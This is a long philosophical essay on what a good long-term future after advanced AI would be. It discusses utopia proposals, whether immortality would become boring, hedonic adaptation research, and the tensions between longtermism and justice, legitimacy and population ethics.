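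Even the largest recent survey of people's hopes isn't much help here. According to The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*, an automated interviewer built by the AI company Anthropic asked 80,508 people in 159 countries what they would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand. People answered about their own lives, and probably few of them were thinking about the distant future. The polls do support a remark in *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a guide to hopeful proposals for the world after human-level AI, that people agree more easily on what counts as a disaster than on what counts as flourishing.

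### From a world without cancer to constant pleasure

Karnofsky responds to this by offering a range of utopias instead of one. The most conservative is the present world without cancer. It isn't exciting, but hardly anyone would object to it, and a reader can improve it by removing hunger, other diseases and anything else she considers plainly bad. In the most radical, everyone feels maximum pleasure all the time, much as in the bliss future. He includes it to complete the range and expects most readers to dislike it.

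Karnofsky puts a third world between them, in which everybody has good health and a comfortable income without having to work, and nobody can physically force anyone else to do anything. Many people spend their time making or enjoying art and games far more ambitious than ours. One work puts its audience through the first fifty years of a fictional person's life, including a long marriage and a painful divorce, and ends when he walks into a bar where a band is playing a song that fits the moment perfectly. Critics review the entire work as a song. People in this world still compete, envy each other and fail in their careers. In a slightly more radical version, meditation has made nearly everyone calmer and kinder, and Karnofsky remarks that this change already makes the world sound a little duller.

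His favorite world contains all of these. Its citizens start in a waiting room with a door to each, and anyone may design another world and add a door. People also choose in advance how they can reconsider. One person might keep a pass code that takes her back to the waiting room at any time. Another might forget that the room exists and find himself there again after ten years, free to return to his life or try another door.

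The rule for reconsidering matters most for someone who chooses the door to constant pleasure. If she could leave with a pass code, she would never use it, because in bliss she would have no wish to leave. If she were instead brought back after ten years, she would have to decide while no longer in bliss, and perhaps while missing it terribly. Neither decision is obviously the fair one, and when she set the rule before going in, she hadn't yet tried bliss.

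Karnofsky expects people to improve the world in small steps, with different people making different choices. Someone from three hundred years ago would find many modern customs horrifying, but he thinks a person who had lived through the changes one at a time might feel all right about them. That is a good reason not to reject a distant future just because it seems strange. But people can also get used to bad changes one at a time, so their eventual approval is weaker evidence that the changes were good than he suggests.

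### Three hundred years at the age of forty-two

Bernard Williams thought that even people who moved into a society that appealed to them would all want to leave eventually, and that the dullness of utopias would not be the only reason. His example in *The Makropulos case* (1973) comes from a play by Karel Čapek. Elina Makropulos, also known as Emilia Marty, was given an elixir of life by her father in the sixteenth century. She is now 342 and stopped ageing at 42. Everything bores her, and she has become cold and indifferent to people. In the end she refuses another dose and dies.

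Williams thinks death is bad for anyone who has what he calls categorical desires, because it would prevent her from satisfying them. These are desires that give a person a reason to stay alive, such as wanting to finish a book or see a daughter grow up. He distinguishes them from desires that depend on being alive, such as wanting a decent dinner if one is going to be around for it. Elina has no categorical desires left, so death would not be bad for her in this way.

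According to Williams, an endless life is worth hoping for only if the person living it is still me and the life suits the aims I have now. If my character stays the same, everything that could happen to someone like me will eventually have happened, and I will react to anything more as Elina does. If my character changes enough to keep me interested, I may have no more reason to look forward to that future than to a stranger's. Williams also considers a life of intellectual inquiry so absorbing that boredom never arises, but doubts it would suit anyone who wasn't already inclined to such inquiry.

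John Martin Fischer, in *Why Immortality is Not so Bad* (1994), replies that although some pleasures wear out, many don't. A person who climbs a mountain to prove that she can overcome her fear of heights may not want to do it again. But good meals, sex, music and prayer can be as satisfying the thousandth time as the first, if she spaces them out. Fischer thinks an immortal could fill her life with a mixture of such pleasures and never tire of it.

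The mixture makes this more plausible than it sounds. If a pleasure takes *k* days to recover fully and a person has *n* such pleasures, she can enjoy a fresh one every day for ever as long as

*n* ≥ *k*.

Thirty pleasures that each recover in a month would be enough for people to go on enjoying life. They wouldn't need new things, so Fischer's argument doesn't require the endless supply of problems that Yudkowsky hoped for. But it depends heavily on each pleasure recovering fully.

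Fischer also objects that Williams demands more of an immortal life than anyone demands of a mortal one. Mortal lives have dull stretches and are still worth living. People also change a great deal between eighteen and eighty, and an eighteen-year-old can care about her old age even though she expects to want different things by then. She seems able to do so as long as she changes gradually and for reasons she could understand. This reply is strong for a life of a few centuries, but over ten thousand years, a long series of reasonable changes might still turn her into someone in whom she would recognise nothing of herself.

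Gorman's reading of Williams avoids the charge of a double standard, but Gorman concludes that even the best version of the argument shows less than Williams wanted. Some people with unusual psychologies might enjoy living forever, though none of us has good reason to count on being one of them. Tsuruta, in *The Makropulos Case Reconsidered*, goes further, concluding that an immortal life can be desirable.

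But people don't have to make Gorman's bet if they can stop. Elina had to take the elixir again to go on living, and she could refuse. If the free and abundant society let people live as long as they liked, someone who grew tired after two thousand years would be no worse off than if she had died at ninety, except perhaps for some bad decades before she decided to stop. Even if everybody eventually grew tired, new people would be born for whom everything was fresh. So Williams's argument against any person wanting to live forever gives us no reason to think that a civilisation would grow stale.

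### Do good conditions wear off?

Psychologists have raised a version of this worry that doesn't depend on immortality. In *Hedonic Relativism and Planning the Good Society* (1971), Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell argued that people judge their circumstances against what they are used to, so improvements soon stop making them happier. They called this a hedonic treadmill.

A small model shows what it would mean for a good future. Let *C* stand for how good someone's conditions are and *E* for the level she has got used to, and suppose that her satisfaction depends only on the gap *G* = *C* − *E*. Each year she gets used to a fraction *a* of the gap. If her conditions improve once and then stay the same, the gap after *t* years is

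*G*(*t*) = (1 − *a*)ᵗ *G*(0).

With *a* at one half, an improvement worth 8 units feels like 1 after three years. But if conditions improve by *g* units every year, the gap settles where the yearly improvement exactly replaces what she gets used to, at

*G* = *g*/*a*.

Improvements of two units a year would keep her 4 units above her starting point for as long as they continued. On this model, people would feel no better in a perfect but unchanging society than in an ordinary one, and they would feel wonderful in a mediocre society that kept improving.

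The best-known evidence for it is *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), in which Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman interviewed 22 winners of large prizes in the Illinois state lottery, 22 people from the same areas who hadn't won, and 29 people recently paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average and the non-winners rated theirs at 3.82, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The winners also took less pleasure in everyday things such as talking to a friend or eating breakfast, with an average rating of 3.33 compared with 3.82 for the non-winners.

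This study doesn't show that nothing makes a lasting difference, though people often cite it as proof. The accident victims rated their present happiness at 2.96, well below the others. The groups were also small. If individual ratings typically vary by about a point, a comparison of 22 people with 22 others can't distinguish a gain of 0.8 from a loss of 0.4. And nobody asked the winners how happy they were until after they had won, so they had to rate their earlier happiness from memory.

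People seem to have a usual level of satisfaction, but later studies that followed the same people for many years show that it can change. In *Unemployment Alters the Set Point for Life Satisfaction* (2004), Richard Lucas and colleagues used fifteen years of interviews with more than 24,000 Germans. People who lost their jobs became less satisfied with their lives and on average didn't fully recover, even after they found work again. Lucas (2007) followed 679 Germans and 272 Britons who became disabled. Their satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, and they adapted little afterwards. There is more evidence that people adapt to pleasant events. In the same German data, people become slightly more satisfied around the time they marry, but most of that gain disappears within a few years. Frank Fujita and Ed Diener (2005) tracked 3,608 Germans for seventeen years and found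 that, for about a quarter of them, satisfaction in the last five years differed significantly from satisfaction in the first five.

*Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini, 2020) is a much better test of the effect of money than the Illinois study. It surveyed more than three thousand Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after a draw, and compared people who had the same chance of winning, so luck alone decided who got the large prizes. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives, and the difference showed no sign of fading over more than a decade. The difference was small, roughly 0.04 standard deviations for every $100,000, and the effects on happiness and mental health were even smaller.

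That last difference matters to philosophers. Someone who holds the preference view can be pleased that the winners' lives were going more as they wanted. A hedonist cares how the winners felt from day to day, and the evidence for a lasting gain in that is much weaker. The Swedish winners also became richer than their neighbours, while in an abundant society everyone would become rich together. If part of the winners' gain came from being ahead of others, that part would disappear in such a society.

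### Work, retirement and variety

*Changing Identity* (2014), by Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb, suggests that much of the harm of unemployment comes from what people expect of each other, so it might not carry over to a world in which machines do all the work. They used the German interviews again to study people who were unemployed until they reached retirement. Retiring hardly changed these people's daily lives, since they had no job before or after, yet they became considerably more satisfied with their lives. Among people who retired from a job, satisfaction changed little on average. This is probably because society expects an unemployed man of sixty to be working but doesn't expect it of a pensioner.

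So people might mind the loss of work much less if nobody had a job to compare themselves with. This is only partly reassuring, because most pensioners can look back on decades of work, which someone born into Bostrom's post-instrumental world could not do. Karnofsky makes a related point about people who would miss doing something important, such as saving lives. Most people don't do that now, and as far as he can tell, those who do aren't noticeably happier or more fulfilled.

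The psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Erin Westgate think researchers who ask only about happiness and meaning have overlooked a third kind of good life. *A Psychologically Rich Life* (published online in 2021) describes it as full of varied and interesting experiences that change how a person sees things. A year abroad that was often lonely and confusing might make a life richer without making it happier or more meaningful. They asked people in nine countries which of the three lives they would choose if they could have only one. Depending on the country, 50 to 70 per cent chose the happy life, 14 to 39 per cent the meaningful one, and 7 to 17 per cent the rich one. A larger share, 28 per cent of Americans and 35 per cent of South Koreans, said that undoing their greatest regret would have made their lives psychologically richer.

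These answers support Yudkowsky up to a point. Some people would give up happiness for variety, which is hard to explain if they value variety only because it is pleasant. But they are a minority everywhere, as Robin Hanson suspected. A future designed for the people who chose richness would be wrong for most of those asked.

### From decades to millennia

All of these studies follow people for a couple of decades at most, and an effect too small for any such study to detect might determine whether people go on enjoying their lives over a much longer period. Suppose a woman listens to her favourite quartet once a week and each hearing reduces her enjoyment of it by 0.001 per cent. After fifty years she would still get about 97 per cent of the original pleasure and would truthfully say that she had never tired of it. After ten thousand years she would get less than 1 per cent. She could not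 find out within a human lifetime whether her pleasure was slowly fading or renewed itself completely, as Fischer's argument requires.

The evidence also comes from evolved brains, and people in the distant future might have different ones. In the model, *a* is a property of the nervous system that engineers might one day be able to lower. Pearce proposes something like this, since he wants to raise people's usual level of happiness instead of improving their circumstances. If it worked, we could infer little about future people from studies of lottery winners.

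The evidence is more useful for the next few generations, whose minds will probably be much like ours. It suggests that preventing unemployment, disability and other lasting misfortunes helps people more than adding luxuries does. Karnofsky's respondents had roughly the same priorities.

### Contented by design

The same engineering could make people satisfied with much less. Satisfaction in the model depends on the gap between *C* and *E*, so a government can raise it by improving people's conditions or by lowering what they are used to, and the second may be far cheaper. In *Brave New World* the state designs and conditions its citizens to be content with whatever it gives them. When the Savage claims the right to be unhappy, the Controller tells him this includes the right to hunger and typhoid, and the Savage accepts. Few readers would accept typhoid, but many share his distrust of contentment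 produced this way.

People already adapt in this way without being engineered to. The economist Amartya Sen argued that someone who has been poor or dominated all her life may learn to want little and take pleasure in small mercies, so that her satisfaction hides how badly off she is. If we judged by satisfaction alone, we would have to say that she needs less help than a rich man who is dissatisfied with his luxuries.

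Imagine the modest just society kept its tedious jobs and altered its clerks so that they loved filing. A hedonist should approve if the clerks felt as much pleasure as they would have felt doing something better. She should object if they had merely stopped complaining, because being satisfied with a life is a judgment about it, not a pleasure. A perfectionist would say the clerks were worse off than before if they no longer wanted to learn anything else. The clerks raise the same difficulty for the preference view as the cello player's pill does.

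Condemning every change of this sort would be too strict. The people in Karnofsky's calmer world have also learnt to be less upset by failure, but they did it themselves through meditation and can still tell a good career from a bad one. One possible test is whether the clerks would still be content if they knew exactly what had been done to them and had spent a year in another job. This would detect a crude alteration but not a thorough one, which would make them prefer filing however long they had worked elsewhere, and be grateful to whoever arranged it.

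## When a better future and a more just one conflict

The clerks who love filing may thank the government for altering them, and a hedonist may agree that the world is better for it. An outsider could still object that the government wronged the clerks by not asking them first, without claiming that it made the world worse.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon distinguishes morality in general from the part that concerns what people owe to each other, where he places justice. Barrett and Schmidt use this distinction in their chapter for *Essays on Longtermism* (Oxford University Press, 2025). If you break a neighbour's window, you in particular owe her the repair, so it isn't enough that somebody pays for it. Reasons of this kind are interpersonal, while reasons to make the world better are impersonal. A rich man who could build a hospital and doesn't may be acting wrongly, but he doesn't owe the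 hospital to any future patient.

The usual case for longtermism appeals to beneficence, and so to impersonal reasons. This puts it in tension with justice, because people who have claims now may lose out to people who have none yet. The future can also lose nearly all its value without anyone having a claim against the people who caused the loss.

### If humanity ended painlessly

Suppose everyone alive freely decides to have no more children. They live long and happy lives, machines look after them in old age, and the last person dies in her sleep. Nobody lies, steals or breaks a promise. Barrett and Schmidt ask whom people would treat unjustly if no later generations came to exist, and it is hard to name anyone.

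On the total view, this would still be an enormous loss. If 10¹⁴ people would otherwise have had lives worth living, whatever the last generation enjoyed could make up for at most a tiny part of that loss. A perfectionist who doesn't add up lives would regret all the science, music and friendship that never happened. On the simplest person-affecting view, the outcome is no worse, because it is worse for nobody.

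Extinction would probably not happen this way. A war that killed everybody would be a terrible injustice to its victims, and that alone is a good reason to prevent it. But with eight billion people alive, a war that killed 99 per cent of them would kill 7.92 billion, and a war that killed everyone would kill only 80 million more. If we measure the injustice by the number of victims, extinction is about 1 per cent worse, whereas on the total view it could be more than ten thousand times worse if the survivors of the smaller war would have recovered and had those 10¹⁴ descendants.

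### People whose existence depends on the choice

Most decisions about the far future won't end humanity, but they do affect who will be born. Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, imagines that people today know climate change will badly affect those who live in two thousand years. They can spend money either on preventing the worst effects or on trivial benefits for the present. Most people would say that choosing the trivial benefits wrongs the people of the future.

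Suppose people choose Y, and Nadia is born two thousand years later with a life worth 40. Had they chosen X, people in her time would have had lives worth 70, but Nadia would never have existed. A child comes from one particular egg and sperm, so parents who meet a year later have different children. The two policies would lead people to take different jobs, move to different towns and marry different partners, and after two thousand years the populations would have no members in common. If Nadia's life is worth living, she can hardly complain that the choice of Y made her worse off. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

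Someone who appeals to impersonal reasons can say that lives worth 70 are better than the same number of lives worth 40, whoever lives them. The problem arises for people who think we owe Nadia something.

According to Barrett and Schmidt, many political philosophers respond that we owe it to future people not to bring them into existence below some threshold of sufficiency, or where others will violate their rights. Nadia has a complaint if the threshold is 50, but not if it is 30, even if Policy X would have led to lives a hundred times better than hers.

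We might instead owe things to whoever ends up in a certain position. A builder owes a sound roof to the children who will use a school in thirty years, though nobody knows who they will be. Floris draws on Rahul Kumar, who thinks that what we owe a person out of respect doesn't depend on which particular person she is. This view fits how people usually talk about later generations. But a critic can reply that Nadia is a particular person when she complains, and she still can't say what the better policy would have done for her.

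Hubin avoids the problem by denying that we owe future people anything. He thinks we have duties of justice *regarding* them that we owe to people alive now. Most parents see their children's interests as partly their own, so anyone who ruins the environment for the next generation wrongs those parents. This argument works well for a generation or two. For anyone much later, Hubin relies on a duty of beneficence, so on his view people who neglected Nadia would act wrongly but not unjustly.

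Floris thinks people wrong her as soon as they choose Policy Y, even if a later generation repairs the climate and she never suffers. He thinks she already has moral status as an "expected person", someone with a sufficient probability of existing, much as the dead can still have claims on us. But he thinks she has less status than the living, because we value expected persons only for the sake of the actual persons they may become. If Y fed starving people instead of providing trivial benefits, and the interests on both sides were equally weighty, Floris thinks people should choose Y.

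It makes sense to give Nadia's claims less weight to reflect the chance that she will never exist. It is less clear why we should discount them any further. Floris replies that once Nadia is born, she will be the equal of anyone alive now, but by then the people who ranked her lower will already have made their choice.

All these proposals concern how people's lives should go if people exist. They don't explain why there should be future people.

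### The Stakes-Sensitivity Argument

Longtermists may not need future people to have claims on us. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and MacAskill argue that when enough good is at stake, people ought to pursue it even if consequentialism is false, that is, even if the rightness of an act doesn't depend wholly on its outcomes. In slightly simplified form, their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

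1. When the outcomes differ enormously in value, no serious constraint stands in the way, and the personal sacrifices are comparatively minor, one ought to choose an option close to the best.
2. The most important decisions people face today meet these conditions.
3. So, in those decisions, one ought to choose an option close to the best.

They argue separately that the near-best options are those that do most for the far future. A constraint here is a moral limit on what one may do to people for the sake of a good result, such as the rule against torture. To support the first premise, they point out that hardly anyone agrees with Kant that you may not lie even to save a friend's life. Most people also think it right in wartime to give up luxuries and even to live apart from their families.

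The qualifications make the first premise modest. Greaves and MacAskill mainly discuss how people choose careers and spend money they've set aside for charity, and nobody violates a right by giving to pandemic research instead of buying bednets. Barrett and Schmidt discuss a version for institutions that drops the qualifications and holds that good outcomes largely outweigh justice and legitimacy when the stakes are high enough. Governments tax, conscript and imprison people, so this version applies to real conflicts with justice, but it is much easier to deny.

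### Jones, Arthur and the volcano

One of Scanlon's examples is a problem for both versions. Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, and he is getting painful shocks. To rescue him, the station would have to interrupt its broadcast of a World Cup match with an hour left. Many people think it should rescue him however many viewers are watching. But if the viewers' enjoyment is good and adds up, the stakes rise without limit as the audience grows. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen concludes that high stakes don't always settle what one ought to do.

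A defender of the argument might say that rescuing Jones is also the better outcome, whatever the size of the audience. Mogensen answers with a series of small steps. It would be better to spare a large number of people a slightly milder pain than to spare Jones his, and better again to spare far more people a pain slightly milder than that. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C, so after enough steps it is better to spare an enormous number of people a minor annoyance than to spare Jones his pain.

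Duties don't always follow this pattern. You ought to turn a train away from five people, even though it will then kill one woman. You ought to let it kill the five rather than push her into its path, even if she would survive with a life barely worth living. But if you must either turn the train onto her or push her into its path, you ought to push her, because that is better for her and worse for nobody. So it may be wrong to leave Jones where he is, even if it is better that everyone sees the match.

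Longtermists mostly want to prevent deaths rather than annoyance, but a tiny reduction in someone's risk of death may be a small benefit. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran examines what follows for contractualism, Scanlon's theory that an act is right if it fits principles nobody could reasonably reject. Under this theory, people can object to a principle only because of how it affects them, and they cannot combine their complaints.

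In her example, 100 million people each have a 0.005 per cent risk of developing a fatal disease, and a cheap pill would remove it. Arthur already has the disease, and an expensive treatment would almost certainly cure him. There is money only for the pills or for Arthur. Let *n* be the number of people at risk, *p* the reduction in each one's risk, and *q* the chance of curing Arthur. Someone who adds up lives chooses the pills if

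*np* > *q*,

and here *np* is 5,000 while *q* is just under 1. The contractualist compares *p* with *q*, finds that 0.00005 is far smaller than 0.99999, and treats Arthur.

She could instead consider the people who will actually fall ill. If the risks to the 100 million are independent, about 5,000 of them will die without the pill, and each of those 5,000 has as strong a complaint as Arthur. But a large asteroid kills everyone or no one, so there is no outcome in which 5,000 die. If it has a 0.005 per cent chance of killing all 100 million, each person's complaint is discounted to 0.005 per cent of its full strength, and Arthur still has the strongest one.

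Curran admits that this looks like a reason to reject contractualism. Suppose a volcano has a 0.05 per cent chance of destroying a city of ten million, and the government can either protect the city or save one patient, Donald. Most people think it should protect the city. She replies that governments run programmes against natural disasters, and a programme is likely to save someone although no single project in it is. With 2,000 such volcanoes, for example, the chance that at least one destroys a city is about 63 per cent.

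This reply makes the answer depend on how we group decisions. Someone could also treat all the work against pandemics, asteroids and nuclear war as one programme. If that programme had a one-in-three chance of preventing a disaster, it would be much more like protecting 2,000 volcanoes than like the pill. So contractualists may have less reason to oppose longtermism if its projects are likely to succeed, which is partly a question of fact.

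Greaves and MacAskill think that refusing to add up small benefits would rule out some duties that people clearly have. For example, a Briton who decided to fight in the Second World War, or a citizen who votes, may have had a duty to do so, even though each gives any particular person only a tiny expected benefit. They concede in a footnote that these examples don't involve giving up a chance to save many identified people. That is a large concession, because someone who helps the far future instead of buying bednets may be giving up such a chance. Karri Heikkinen advises longtermists to argue against views on which small claims can't be added up, rather than try to accommodate them. That seems right, since Arthur's doctor can't satisfy both sides.

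### Whether the stakes are really so high

Someone with a person-affecting view can reject the second premise, because most of the vast number of people who make the stakes high may never exist. Mogensen accepts for the sake of argument that a future full of better lives is a better future, but questions whether anyone has a duty to produce it. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, present actions that replace one future population with a happier one don't increase any particular person's wellbeing. In his example, Hiroko can have a mildly happy child or no child. It might be better if she had the child, but few people think it would be wrong not to.

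Greaves and MacAskill reply that governments clearly ought to fight climate change. Nearly all the expected damage will fall on people not yet born, and any serious climate policy will change which people are born. If we had no duty to improve lives in such cases, we would have very little reason to act.

The reply succeeds against anyone who thinks the non-identity problem cancels our duties to later generations, but it doesn't answer Hiroko's view. A person can consistently think that we ought to leave a decent climate for any people who exist in two thousand years, and that we have no duty to make sure there are any. Hiroko would accept part of longtermism but not its usual reason for treating extinction as far worse than other disasters.

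*In Defense of Stakes-Sensitivity* suggests that duty may not matter much here. Good people want to act well, not merely do their duty, so they could have decisive reasons to improve the future even if nobody could blame them for failing to. That is persuasive advice for someone choosing a career, but a government that wants to compel people needs more justification than that its project is admirable.

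### Moral horrors and the right to rule

Even Nozick thought that preventing "catastrophic moral horrors" might justify overriding people's rights, though he left the question largely open. This exception could cover a great deal of what concerns longtermists, including nuclear war and engineered plagues. Barrett and Schmidt suggest that longtermists might extend it to outcomes that would be equally disastrous not to achieve. That extension seems doubtful, because people who settle for the modest just society when they could have had the free and abundant one may lose most of the value within reach, but they are not living through a horror.

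Greaves and MacAskill consider whether their argument would justify atrocities. They ask whether the guillotine would be justified if the French Revolution made the world more liberal and democratic in the long run. They say no, because constraints against such acts are absolute or close to it, and because people can almost always achieve a similar long-term good in some other way. France could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror. The second reason is plausible, but people in the middle of a revolution may sincerely believe they have no other way, so the case against atrocities has to rest mainly on the constraints.

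Legitimacy, a government's right to rule, is harder to set aside than most political values. Depending on the theory, it requires the consent of the governed, fair democratic procedures, or laws that all reasonable citizens can accept. Voters mostly don't share longtermist priorities, so a government that pursued them anyway might be illegitimate on all three theories, and the good it did couldn't easily make up for that. Some philosophers argue that emergencies widen a government's legitimate powers, as the 2020 pandemic arguably did, and that climate change may be an emergency of this kind. But the future is always at stake, so an emergency declared on its behalf would never end, and Barrett and Schmidt think longtermists themselves should worry about a government that declared one.

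Tyler John argues that if governments must justify themselves to the people they rule, they must also justify themselves to later generations, because they dominate or coerce them too. Ludvig Beckman denies that present governments rule future people, since later generations can change any law they inherit. Beckman is right about ordinary laws, but his argument is weaker if a government can design future people's minds or hand permanent control to machines, because later generations may then be unwilling or unable to change what they inherit.

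### Promoting justice over all time

Someone who cares most about justice could try to combine that concern with longtermism. Suppose you could press a button that would remove all the injustice in a distant country, or prevent it in the distant future. It seems you ought to press it, even if nobody there has a claim on you. Rawls thought everyone has a natural duty to support just institutions and help establish them. If this includes a duty to promote justice wherever it can exist, and most people who will ever live are still to come, then most of the justice you could promote lies in the future. Barrett and Schmidt call this view justice longtermism.

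The trouble comes in deciding what to promote. Let *n* be the number of people who ever live, *i* the average amount of injustice each of them suffers, and *j* the average amount of just treatment each receives. Someone who wants to minimise total injustice wants

*n* × *i*

to be as small as possible. Unless *i* can be brought to exactly zero, the surest way to do this is to set *n* to zero, so she has a reason to welcome extinction. Other considerations might outweigh this reason, but Barrett and Schmidt expect that many people would find it hard to accept even so. Someone who wants to maximise *n* × *j* has a reason to create more people simply so that there are more of them to treat justly. Yet nobody thinks India is more just than Iceland because it has more inhabitants.

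Using the average avoids both results, but it would oddly give a perfectly just society a reason to stop having children, since any injustice in the next century would lower its average.

It seems better to make the duty conditional: if there will be people, we ought to do what we can to ensure they live under just institutions. This explains why one should press the button, and it favours neither extinction nor a larger population. But it also gives us no reason to prevent the painless ending described above, so anyone who thinks that ending would be a tragedy has to explain why in some other way.

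### Whether just societies do better in the long run

Conflicts between justice and a good future may be rarer in practice than in theory. Pandemics harm disadvantaged people most, so preparing for them both prevents injustice now and reduces a long-term risk. Barrett and Schmidt cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that most efforts to reduce the risk of extinction would pass the cost-benefit tests of rich countries even if only people alive today counted.

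The evidence about institutions is thinner. Barrett and Schmidt know of only one systematic attempt to measure how well governments pursue long-run goals, and it found a strong positive correlation with democracy. Authoritarian governments have poor environmental records, and democracies on average do better on health and human rights. These comparisons cover existing countries over decades, not centuries. Democracies also tend to be rich, and wealth might explain both their politics and their concern for the future.

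Much of the rest is conjecture. Barrett and Schmidt claim that just institutions promote long-term value, but they call this claim speculative. They suggest that people who gain from unequal power use it to shape the rules, which can prevent injustice from being corrected. A society that ignores what some members say may also learn more slowly from its mistakes. Both mechanisms are familiar from history, but nobody knows whether they would still operate in ten thousand years, or in a society run by machines.

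The case for freedom relies more on reasoning than on data. If we don't know which values are right, we shouldn't fix any permanently, and free societies are less likely to do so. A convinced hedonist who knows how to make hedonium won't find this persuasive, because she is sure her values are right. She should still worry that somebody with different convictions might use the same power first.

Freedom can also be part of the danger. Bostrom asks what people should do if anyone could one day build a weapon as destructive as a nuclear bomb in their own garden, and whether preventing this might require surveillance of everyone. Schmidt, in *The Freedom of Future People*, expects the freedom of present and future people to need mostly the same things, but he accepts that some restrictions are justified now, such as those that limit climate change.

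Economic equality is more contested. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks longtermists should mostly ignore it and pursue sustainable growth, because growth compounds. An extra 1 per cent a year makes a society about seven times richer after two centuries than it would otherwise be. Schmidt and Daan Juijn reply that more equal societies probably emit less greenhouse gas and are harder for a small elite to capture. If they are right, greater equality might protect the institutions that long-run growth depends on.

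### How a great future comes about

Two societies a thousand years from now could be equally free and abundant, with the same daily life, but have different histories. In the first, people built their society through argument, elections and compromise. In the second, a small group seized the world's most powerful machines, abolished elections, carried out its plan and eventually gave the power back. MacAskill's series sets aside whether the process matters in itself, so it doesn't settle whether beginning with a coup makes the second society worth less.

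A hedonist should say that a society people made for themselves is no better than one they were given, as long as nobody's experience differs. Others might disagree. If the value of a climb can depend on whether anyone had climbed the mountain before, the value of a society might depend on whether its people made it. Yudkowsky objects to helpers that leave people nothing to decide, so he has a similar reason to prefer the society that people chose.

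Suppose the coup would lead to a future worth 0.9 on MacAskill and Moorhouse's scale, and the legitimate process to one worth 0.7. Someone who thinks an unjust origin removes a fraction *d* of a future's value prefers the legitimate process if

0.9 × (1 − *d*) < 0.7,

which is true when *d* is more than about 22 per cent. It is hard to believe that a wrong lasting a few decades could spoil so much of what happens over the following millennia. But someone can refuse to support the coup without believing it. The people whose votes the group took away had a claim to them, and a discount on the value of the future does nothing to satisfy that claim. It would even permit the coup whenever the discount was small enough. Justice is more plausible as a limit on how people may pursue a future than as a deduction from its score.

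If the group never gave the power back, the injustice would be part of the future, and people living then could demand an end to it.

The group also couldn't know in advance that its plan would reach 0.9. MacAskill's aim is "viatopia", a state in which society can guide itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He thinks such a society would probably let many moral views flourish, keep many possible futures open and make major decisions through thoughtful reflection. This is a good practical argument against coups, but it rests on the likely results of an open process. Rawls would want people to have a say even if somebody could prove that they would make slightly worse choices.

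### A network that lasts eight hundred years

A republic of ten million people can build an energy network that will last for eight hundred years. Building it would reduce the wellbeing of everyone now alive from 50 to 40, where 45 is enough for a decent life. It would raise the wellbeing of the 100 million people who live there later from 50 to 70. Three-fifths of the voters reject the plan, and the government considers building the network anyway.

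On the total view, the present generation would lose 10 million × 10 = 100 million units, and later generations would gain 100 million × 20 = 2 billion, twenty times as much. On this view, it doesn't matter that the network would change who is born, or that nobody now alive agreed to the loss, unless ignoring the vote would have bad effects of its own.

On Rawls's view, if the republic's just institutions are already secure, its people have no duty of justice to make their descendants richer, and the government may not overrule them. If those institutions would collapse without the network, the people would have a duty to save for it, though only at a fair rate. Nozick would object to taxing people for the project at all, but the two-fifths who voted for it could raise the money themselves. A sufficiency theorist would oppose the plan because it pushes ten million people below 45 to benefit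 people who would have had enough anyway.

| View | Should the government build it? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | Yes | Harm from ignoring the vote that outweighs the gain |
| Rawls | No | Voters agree, and the burden is fair to the worst-off |
| Nozick | No | The present energy supply violates other people's rights, and only the network would stop it |
| Sufficiency theory | No | Without the network, later generations would fall below 45 |

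Now suppose that without the network people would gradually and contentedly stop having children, and the republic would be empty in a century. On the total view, the loss from not building it rises from 2 billion units to 7 billion, because 100 million lives worth 70 units each would never be lived. Under the other three theories, people who never exist have no complaint, so the case for compelling anyone to pay is no stronger than before. The citizens could still change their minds and vote for the network because they want people to live on their land in eight hundred years.

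## How much of the possible value a single mistake could lose

Suppose the republic's citizens do vote for the network, and eight hundred years later their descendants live as freely and as well as people in the free and abundant society. Many people would say these descendants have most of what a good future can offer. Someone who thinks so needn't care how people spend their time, as long as they can live as they want. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) call this position "easygoing liberalism" and argue that it is probably mistaken.

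"No Easy Eutopia" calls a moral view easygoing if many of the likely futures come close to the best one, and fussy if few do. More exactly, a view is fussy if the chance of a mostly-great future is very small, say below 1 per cent, assuming that humanity survives and that people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best possible outcomes. The paper argues that most plausible moral views are fussy.

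People can still hit a narrow target if they aim at it. MacAskill points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to make them.

### Flaws that a happy society might not notice

Moorhouse and MacAskill write that since people took up farming, most have lived in societies that kept slaves, subjugated women or punished criminals with great cruelty, and often even the victims didn't see that this was wrong. People of almost every moral outlook also think the present world is deeply flawed, though for different reasons. An opponent of abortion objects to the more than 70 million abortions a year, a cosmopolitan objects to the deaths of millions of children from preventable diseases, and a religious believer thinks most of humanity follows the wrong faith.

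An easygoing liberal could say that much of this history supports her view. Slavery denied people freedom, and the children die because they are poor. She might compare humanity to someone who is content with everything in her life except her chronic pain. If doctors find a cure, her life can soon be close to ideal, however bad it is now. Farm animals are a weaker example for her, since people have tended to eat more meat as they got richer. But the free and abundant society has very little animal suffering by definition. To show that it could still fall far short, Moorhouse and MacAskill need to identify flaws that its description doesn't rule out.

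A future society might act on the wrong account of wellbeing, building happiness machines when knowledge and friendship matter, or the reverse. It might also stay too small. On the total view, a galaxy full of flourishing people could be billions of times as valuable as a society confined to one solar system. Nobody in the smaller society would notice the loss, because a larger population needn't make them better off. On a critical-level view, people could make the opposite mistake and create huge numbers of lives too short to be worth adding.

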